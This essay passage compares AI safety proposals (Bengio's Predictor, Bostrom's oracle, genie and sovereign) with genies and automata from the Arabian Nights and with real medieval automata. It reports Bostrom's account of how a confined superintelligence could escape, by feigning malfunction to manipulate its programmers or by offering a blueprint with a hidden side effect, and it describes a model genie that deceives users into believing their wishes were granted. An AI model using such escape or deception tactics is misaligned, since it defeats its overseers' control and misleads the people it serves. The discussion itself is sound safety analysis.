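Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, wants to keep the oracle's advantages. He and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which cites earlier work on controlling oracles. Its central component is a Predictor, which estimates how probable a statement is given the evidence in its training data. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), from Bengio's organisation LawZero and several universities, argues that such a system can predict what agents will do without being an agent itself.

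The argument depends on how the Predictor is trained. A system rewarded for what happens after it answers may acquire goals that nobody specified. The Predictor's training is meant to reward only accuracy, so that it has no reason to prefer an answer because of its effects. Bostrom tried to stop his oracle from manipulating its questioners by limiting its goal to one question, whereas Bengio's group tries to avoid giving the Predictor any goal about the world.

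*Superintelligence 15* quotes an old objection by Yudkowsky to plans of this kind. He held that even a question-answerer needs goals to decide how to think, because finding a superintelligent answer among all possible responses takes a powerful search. LawZero replies with a formal argument about a Predictor that comes close to ideal probabilities, but the argument doesn't cover how close training can bring a real system to them.

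This revives the oracle, but people can still use it inside a genie. *AI Safety* (2026) describes an arrangement in which a separate agent receives the goal and proposes an action, such as installing a software patch. The Predictor forecasts the consequences, and safety rules then let the action through, send it to a human or block it. This is much like Bostrom's genie that previews and refuses, except that an oracle supplies the preview. Bostrom raised a difficulty with a similar scheme for checking an oracle's answers. To check every kind of answer, the checker would have to be another superintelligent oracle, which people would then have to trust. LawZero is betting that a checker without goals is easier to trust than an agent.

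### Who holds the lamp

If confinement were all that mattered, Bostrom would rank the oracle safest, then the genie, then the sovereign. He does not settle on that ranking because a working oracle or genie gives enormous power to whoever controls it. A sovereign's makers could design it to favour nobody in particular and to resist later attempts to change its aims. Arbital similarly notes that a sovereign's makers face temptation mainly during development, while a genie's users face it with every command.

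The trouble in "Aladdin" is that the lamp works perfectly when the sorcerer steals it. Bostrom considers a genie that obeys only a designated authority, and notes that somebody could still corrupt or blackmail that authority. This restriction would have stopped the sorcerer, but not his brother, who works through the lamp's rightful owner.

### Out of the bottle

The fisherman in the Nights gets the genie back into the bottle almost at once, although in ordinary English "letting the genie out of the bottle" means doing something that nobody can undo.

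In his 2015 TED talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* (transcript on Amara), Bostrom warns against confidence in our ability to keep "a superintelligent genie locked up in its bottle forever", and adds, "Sooner or later, it will out." Human hackers already find bugs in secure software, and they reach machines with no network connection by tricking employees. A confined AI might pretend to malfunction so that programmers open it up and read something designed to manipulate them. It might also give them the blueprint for an attractive technology with a hidden side effect, which an oracle could do too. HotAir's *How to create super-intelligent machines that won't kill us* quotes a stronger version from the same year, in which he says the bottle will not hold "even for a short time". He proposes building an AI that shares our values, so that it remains safe after it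 escapes.

The tale supports Bostrom more than the ifrit's recapture suggests. The fisherman gets the ifrit back into the jar only by outwitting him, and nobody could count on outwitting a superintelligence. The ifrit then talks his way out again, as Bostrom fears an AI would, by swearing an oath that the fisherman cannot check.

A reader discussing the talk in *Nick Bostrom's TED talk on Superintelligence is now online* thought Bostrom had left out a stronger argument, which was that even a perfect bottle would hold only one genie and would not stop somebody else from building an unsafe one.

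### Two genies in one village

*The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026) models a village where people can choose between two genies, one at each end. Westly always claims to have granted the wish and does whatever will make the wisher believe it. It represents, in an extreme form, an AI that people train by rewarding answers they approve of. Eastly weighs the harm to the wisher and the village, sometimes suggests a different wish, and then grants or refuses. It scores each possible action for greed, ego, aggression and deceit, a list taken from Jain ethics, and chooses the action with the lowest weighted total. Because refusing is always an option, Eastly never chooses an action that it scores as worse than doing nothing.

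Villagers sometimes compare notes with a neighbour who uses the other genie, and they tend to switch to whichever seems better. If word about both genies spreads equally well, Eastly's apparent advantage is

*u* + *W* − *M* − *B* + (*A* + *B*) × *s*

Here *u* is how much more useful Eastly is to the wisher personally, and *W* is the value villagers place on the extra harm Eastly avoids. *M* is how much Westly exaggerates its own success, and *B* is how much newcomers underrate Eastly. *A* is how much exaggeration gossip can undo, and *s* is the share of villagers who have heard the gossip, which grows as more of them use Eastly.

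In one of Lewis-Sandy's main settings, *M* and *W* are 1, *u* is −0.1, *A* is 0.8 and *B* is 0.3. Eastly then looks worse by 0.4 when nobody has heard the gossip and better by 0.7 when everybody has. The two genies are equal when the gossip has reached about 36% of the village.

The main result is that, under suitable conditions, the village has a tipping point. The village drifts back to Westly below that point, while Eastly very probably takes over completely above it. The village must also be the right size. If the tipping point is at 40% of villagers, the proof needs more than ten villagers who form their views independently. The number of independent villagers also has an upper limit, because the expected wait for Eastly to take over grows exponentially with that number while the village uses up its resources.

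Eastly can spread through the whole village and still leave it worse off. Suppose the villagers say that they value honesty above everything, and Eastly weights its scores accordingly. It may then grant a greedy wish that involves no deceit, which pleases the wisher but harms everyone else later. This can happen only if Eastly is far more useful to its users than Westly, by about 0.8 on the scale above. But once everybody uses Eastly, there is no rival left to compare it with, and nothing in the model corrects the mistake.

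Lewis-Sandy checked the core of the mathematics by computer, so the doubts are about the assumptions. The assumptions are that villagers can eventually tell whether a wish came true, that they talk to one another, that they hear a fair sample of what happened, that the village never forgets a harm, and that its resources never recover. The first assumption is the most demanding, because people often consult an AI on matters they can't check for themselves. Westly's whole skill is making people believe that it has granted their wish, and if it were good enough at this, there would be no disappointed villagers to start the gossip.

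## Brass horsemen, mechanical guards and the ebony horse

The genies discussed so far all make choices, even the slave of the lamp, who refuses one order. The Nights also contains figures of brass, copper, gold and wood that move by themselves but don't seem to make choices. Modern readers often call them early robots. The older word is automaton (plural automata), a constructed figure that moves or acts by itself, whether through machinery or magic.

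### The City of Brass

"The City of Brass" begins with a caliph who wants to see the brass bottles in which Solomon sealed rebellious jinn. He sends Musa, his governor in the west, to find some. Both men were real, and Arab geographers were telling versions of the expedition by the tenth century. The story reached the Nights much later, through the large Egyptian version.

In Burton's translation, which Project Gutenberg reproduces, Musa's party comes to a brass horseman on a hill. An inscription on his lance tells travellers who don't know the way to the city to rub his hand. Musa rubs it, and the figure spins round and stops facing away from the road they had been taking, in what turns out to be the right direction.

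Further on they find an ifrit called Dahish, sunk to the armpits in a stone pillar where Solomon has imprisoned him until Judgement Day. Dahish gives directions too, but first he tells them his story. He used to speak from inside a carnelian idol. A king who worshipped the idol asked it whether to fight Solomon. Dahish knew nothing of Solomon's power and boasted that he would win, so the king went to war and lost.

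The city has several kinds of defence. Twelve men climb the wall, one after another, and throw themselves to their deaths. The guide, Abd al-Samad, goes up next and sees what lured them, beautiful women beckoning from what looks like a lake. He recites from the Qur'an and they vanish. Then he finds a second brass horseman, on a golden gate, with instructions written in its palm. He turns a pin in its navel twelve times and the gate opens. (In Litres' *The Arabian Nights*, the pin is "in the middle of the front of the horseman's body".) The next gate has ordinary locks, and he takes the keys from a dead gatekeeper.

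Everybody in the city starved to death in a seven-year drought, when their messengers could not find anyone who would trade wheat for pearls. Their queen lies embalmed on a couch, with quicksilver behind her eyes, and looks so lifelike that Musa greets her. Two copper statues of slaves stand on the steps of the couch, one holding a mace and the other a sword. The queen left a message on a gold tablet saying that visitors may take all the treasure they can, but anyone who touches what is on her body will destroy himself. Talib, Musa's vizier, argues that a dead woman needs only a cotton dress. He climbs the steps, and one statue hits him in the back while the other cuts off his head.

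The statues don't quite enforce the queen's rule. She forbids robbery, but they strike as soon as Talib comes within reach, before he has touched anything. Presumably they would also have killed someone who approached without meaning to steal. The storyteller doesn't pursue this possibility, since Talib has just announced that he means to rob her, and Musa blames his greed. Whoever set the statues there is dead, so nobody can give them new orders. Musa's men load their camels with the other treasure and leave.

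### The brass boatman

The Third Dervish's tale, like the fisherman's, belongs to the old core of the Nights. The dervish, a wandering religious beggar whom Burton calls a Kalandar, was once a king named Ajib. A current carries his ships to the Magnet Mountain, which pulls the nails out of them. A brass rider sits on a brass horse at the summit, with a lead tablet of talismans on his chest. The captain says the rider is what destroys people, and that the spell will last until the rider falls.

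Ajib gets ashore on a plank. In a dream, a voice tells him where to dig up a brass bow and three lead arrows, which also carry talismans. The voice promises that after he shoots the rider, another man of brass will come for him in a boat, and warns him not to name God on board. Ajib shoots the rider into the sea.

The boatman, who wears a similar lead tablet, rows for ten days. Ajib keeps silent until he sees the Islands of Safety, when he shouts "Allah! Allah!" in relief. This breaks the condition, so the boat tips him into the water and sinks, even though he spoke out of gratitude to God. A jinni might have made allowances, as the slave of the lamp did for Aladdin.

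### The ebony horse

Diyab told Galland a version of "The Ebony Horse" in May 1709, but unlike "Aladdin", the tale has its own Arabic history. An Arabic manuscript about two centuries older mentions a story called "The Horse of Ebony", and a similar tale appears in a separate collection, *One Hundred and One Nights*.

In Burton's translation from the Arabic, three inventors bring gifts to the king of Persia at a festival. An Indian offers a gold figure of a man with a trumpet, to stand at the city gate. If an enemy enters, the figure will blow the trumpet and the enemy will be "seized with a palsy and drop down dead". A Greek offers a gold peacock with twenty-four chicks. It pecks one chick every hour, and at the end of the month it opens its beak to show a crescent moon. A Persian offers an ebony horse that can fly a year's journey in a day. The king tries all three gifts, declares himself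 satisfied and promises each man one of his daughters.

The trial proves very little about the trumpeter. It blows its trumpet, but nobody tests it with an enemy or asks how a gold statue would recognise one. Of all these devices, the trumpeter has the job that most obviously calls for judgement, but it is never mentioned again.

The youngest princess is horrified by the Persian, who is a hundred years old and hideous, and her brother, the prince, takes her side. When the prince tries out the horse, the Persian takes revenge by showing him only the pin that makes it rise. The prince is close to the sun before it occurs to him that the man who made a pin for going up must also have made one for coming down. He feels all over the horse and finds a screw on each shoulder. The right one makes the horse climb faster, and the left one slows it and brings it gently down. He teaches himself to steer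 during the descent.

The horse works for anyone who knows about the pins. Its inventor later uses it to kidnap the princess whom the prince has brought home from Sana'a, in Yemen. A Greek king captures both of them, but he doesn't know how the horse works and can only put it in his treasury. The prince, disguised as a doctor, tells the king that a devil in the horse is driving the princess mad. He offers to expel it, says he and the princess must sit on the horse, and flies away with her. In the ending, which Sacred-Texts reproduces, the prince's father breaks up the horse and destroys "its mechanism for flight".

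### Mechanism, talisman or magic

A talisman is an object that is supposed to draw its power from the words or signs on it. In the tales, some of the devices work by talismans, others work by craftsmanship, and some are not explained.

| Device | What sets it off | What stops it | How the tale accounts for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horseman on the hill | A rub of its hand | It stops by itself | No explanation |
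| Horseman on the gate | Twelve turns of a pin | It stops by itself | No explanation, but the pin suggests a mechanism |
| Copper guards | Somebody coming within reach | Nothing in the story | No explanation |
| Rider on the Magnet Mountain | Unclear | Lead arrows with talismans on them | Talisman |
| Brass boatman | The fall of the rider | A passenger naming God | Talisman |
| Gold trumpeter | An enemy entering the city | Unclear | An inventor's skill, though the effect on the enemy looks like magic |
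| Gold peacock | The passing of each hour | Unclear | An inventor's skill |
| Ebony horse | The right-hand pin | The left-hand pin | An inventor's skill, though several characters call it sorcery |

The last column simplifies the tales. The three inventors are master craftsmen who are also "versed in the knowledge of occult truths", and Burton calls the Persian a sage, a magician and a sorcerer within a few pages. The word "mechanism" is Burton's Victorian English, so it is weak evidence about Arabic engineering. The horse's belly fills with air before it takes off, which sounds like an attempt at a physical explanation, but the story offers no others.

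Each of these devices follows a fixed rule. The jinni who wanted to kill the merchant spared him in exchange for three good stories, and the fisherman got his ifrit back into the jar by pretending to doubt him. Neither method would work on the copper guards, which can't be curious or vain or bear a grudge. A traveller who knows a device's rule can rely on it, as Abd al-Samad does when he follows the instructions in the horseman's palm.

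Two of the plots depend on somebody confusing the two kinds of being. Dahish's king thought he was consulting an idol, but an overconfident jinni was answering him. The Greek king believed there was a devil in the ebony horse, which was only a machine, and he lost both the horse and the princess. The second trick would work less well as a joke if the audience couldn't tell a machine from a spirit.

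### Machines that people really built

Medieval engineers in the Middle East did build automata, and the best evidence is their own books explaining how. The University of Helsinki's *Summary of the ‘Ancient Thoughts on Robots and Science’ AMME Seminar* traces the craft to Alexandria in the third century BCE, where engineers wrote manuals for mechanical scenes like those shown in temples and theatres. Engineers in Byzantium and the Islamic world, especially in Baghdad, drew on the Greek texts and designed more complicated machines.

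In the ninth century three brothers in Baghdad, the Banu Musa, drew on the work of the Greek engineer Hero of Alexandria. According to the Leiden Medievalists Blog's *Robots at a medieval court*, one of them compiled a book of about 100 devices that work by air and water. Around 1206 the engineer Ismail al-Jazari, who served a dynasty in what is now south-eastern Turkey, finished his *Book of Knowledge of Ingenious Mechanical Devices*. It describes fifty machines, with drawings and instructions detailed enough that modern engineers have built working copies. On his grandest water clock, metal falcons drop balls onto cymbals every hour, and mechanical trumpeters sound at set times.

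Compared with a clock like that, the Greek's peacock looks like a fairly modest exaggeration. The inventor's nationality also fits, since automata had become emblematic of Greek culture in other countries, according to the University of Helsinki summary. An engineer could also have made the trumpeter blow its trumpet, but not pick out an enemy and kill him, and nobody could have built the ebony horse.

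The evidence for automata in the caliphs' palaces is weaker than the evidence for the engineers' books. The eleventh-century scholar al-Khatib al-Baghdadi writes that Byzantine ambassadors visiting Baghdad in 917 walked through 24 rooms of carpets, gilt armour and exotic animals, and near the end saw a silver tree with whistling silver birds. Another eleventh-century writer describes a golden tree with mechanical birds that the ninth-century caliph al-Mutawakkil ordered melted down when he fell ill. Archaeology Wiki notes that no physical trace of any palace automaton has survived, and that only Arabic writers mention the ones at receptions in Baghdad. These stories flattered the caliphs, who were competing with the Byzantine emperors to impress each other's envoys. But the birds at least were feasible, since Hero's manual, which was translated into Arabic in Baghdad, has a chapter on making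 mechanical birds sing.

Baghdad's most famous horseman is mostly legend. Al-Khatib passes on a story that a statue of a horseman stood on the great green dome of the caliph al-Mansur's palace, in the middle of the eighth-century city, and would point its lance towards any place where rebels were about to appear. The dome fell in a storm in 941. There may well have been a statue, perhaps one that turned with the wind, but the thirteenth-century geographer Yaqut dismissed the story of its warnings as a lie.

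In a note to the Third Dervish's tale, Burton lists similar reports from further west. They include a bronze horseman in the Canary Islands whose spear pointed west, and a copper statue that a Yemeni king, after losing an army in the desert, put up to tell travellers there was nothing beyond. These statues only mark a limit or a direction, as does the horseman on Musa's hill, although it also turns.

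The court automata may also have been linked to the jinn through Solomon, who commanded the winds, the birds and the jinn. Leiden Medievalists Blog suggests that caliphs displayed metal birds, which used moving air to sing, to associate themselves with him. If so, the real machines in Baghdad alluded to the same king whose seal keeps the ifrits in their jars.

### Were they early robots?

Literary critics and historians make the modern claim, usually in passing. Tearle (2022), in *A Summary and Analysis of 'The Ebony Horse' from the Arabian Nights*, writes that the tale "even borders on being 'science fiction' before the genre existed", citing the inventor and his flying horse. Popular lists of early robots also often include the brass horsemen and copper guards.

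The claim works best for the ebony horse. Nobody controls it with a spell, and the prince saves his life by reasoning about how its maker must have designed it, as the heroes of much science fiction do. The claim works less well for "The City of Brass", where the people who fitted the gate with a pin also seem to have enchanted the wall. That story spends far more words on inscriptions about death, which make Musa weep until he faints, than on moving figures. The brass boatman, whose boat capsizes when somebody names God, is hardly a robot.

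"Robot" is also an awkward word for these figures. It comes from Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, in which artificial workers eventually rebel against the people they serve. No automaton in these tales rebels, although Solomon's jinn did, and he imprisoned them in bottles as punishment.

Writers on AI have almost never used the automata. Wiener, Yudkowsky, Bostrom, and Schneier and Raghavan all used a genie or a magical wish, and when Schneier and Raghavan needed an artificial figure, they chose the golem. One likely reason for passing over the automata is that nobody makes a wish to a brass horseman, so he can't illustrate a badly worded request. The copper guards would have illustrated Wiener's point about a machine that follows instructions literally much better than the fisherman's ifrit did.

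The mechanical guards are a poor analogy for current AI, though, because somebody must have decided exactly what they would do, and they can't understand what the queen meant. A jinni with views of his own is closer to a model like o3, so AI writers have lost little by overlooking the guards.

### The jinn-bot

Samit Basu's novel *The Jinn-Bot of Shantiport* (2023) combines the jinni and the automaton. It retells "Aladdin" in a decaying city on another planet, where the jinni is a machine that grants three wishes and has almost unlimited power over other technology.

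Brett (2025), in *Review of The Jinn-Bot of Shantiport*, reads the book as mainly about every thinking being's right to its own identity. Much of that argument concerns Bador, a monkey-shaped automaton with a jinni's temperament. The parents of the heroine, Lina, built him, and he considers himself her brother. "She's my sister and I am programmed to love her," he says. He wants the law to treat bots as equals, and he resents that Lina and her mother, Zohra, keep secrets from him. They fear that the city's rulers could capture him and read his thoughts.

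Lina and Zohra disagree about how to use the jinn-bot. Lina wants it to solve problems that people have failed to solve for thousands of years. Zohra, a former revolutionary, would ask it only for small advantages that are unlikely to cause a disaster. She objects to Lina's plan partly because the jinn-bot is an unknown technology and nobody has found out what its interests are. More knowledge might answer that objection. But she also wants a society that governs itself, and "Tech cannot give us that, no foreign intelligence can". This second objection would hold even if the machine turned out to be entirely benevolent.

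Zohra at least raises the question of what the jinn-bot wants. Aladdin never asks this about the slave of the lamp.
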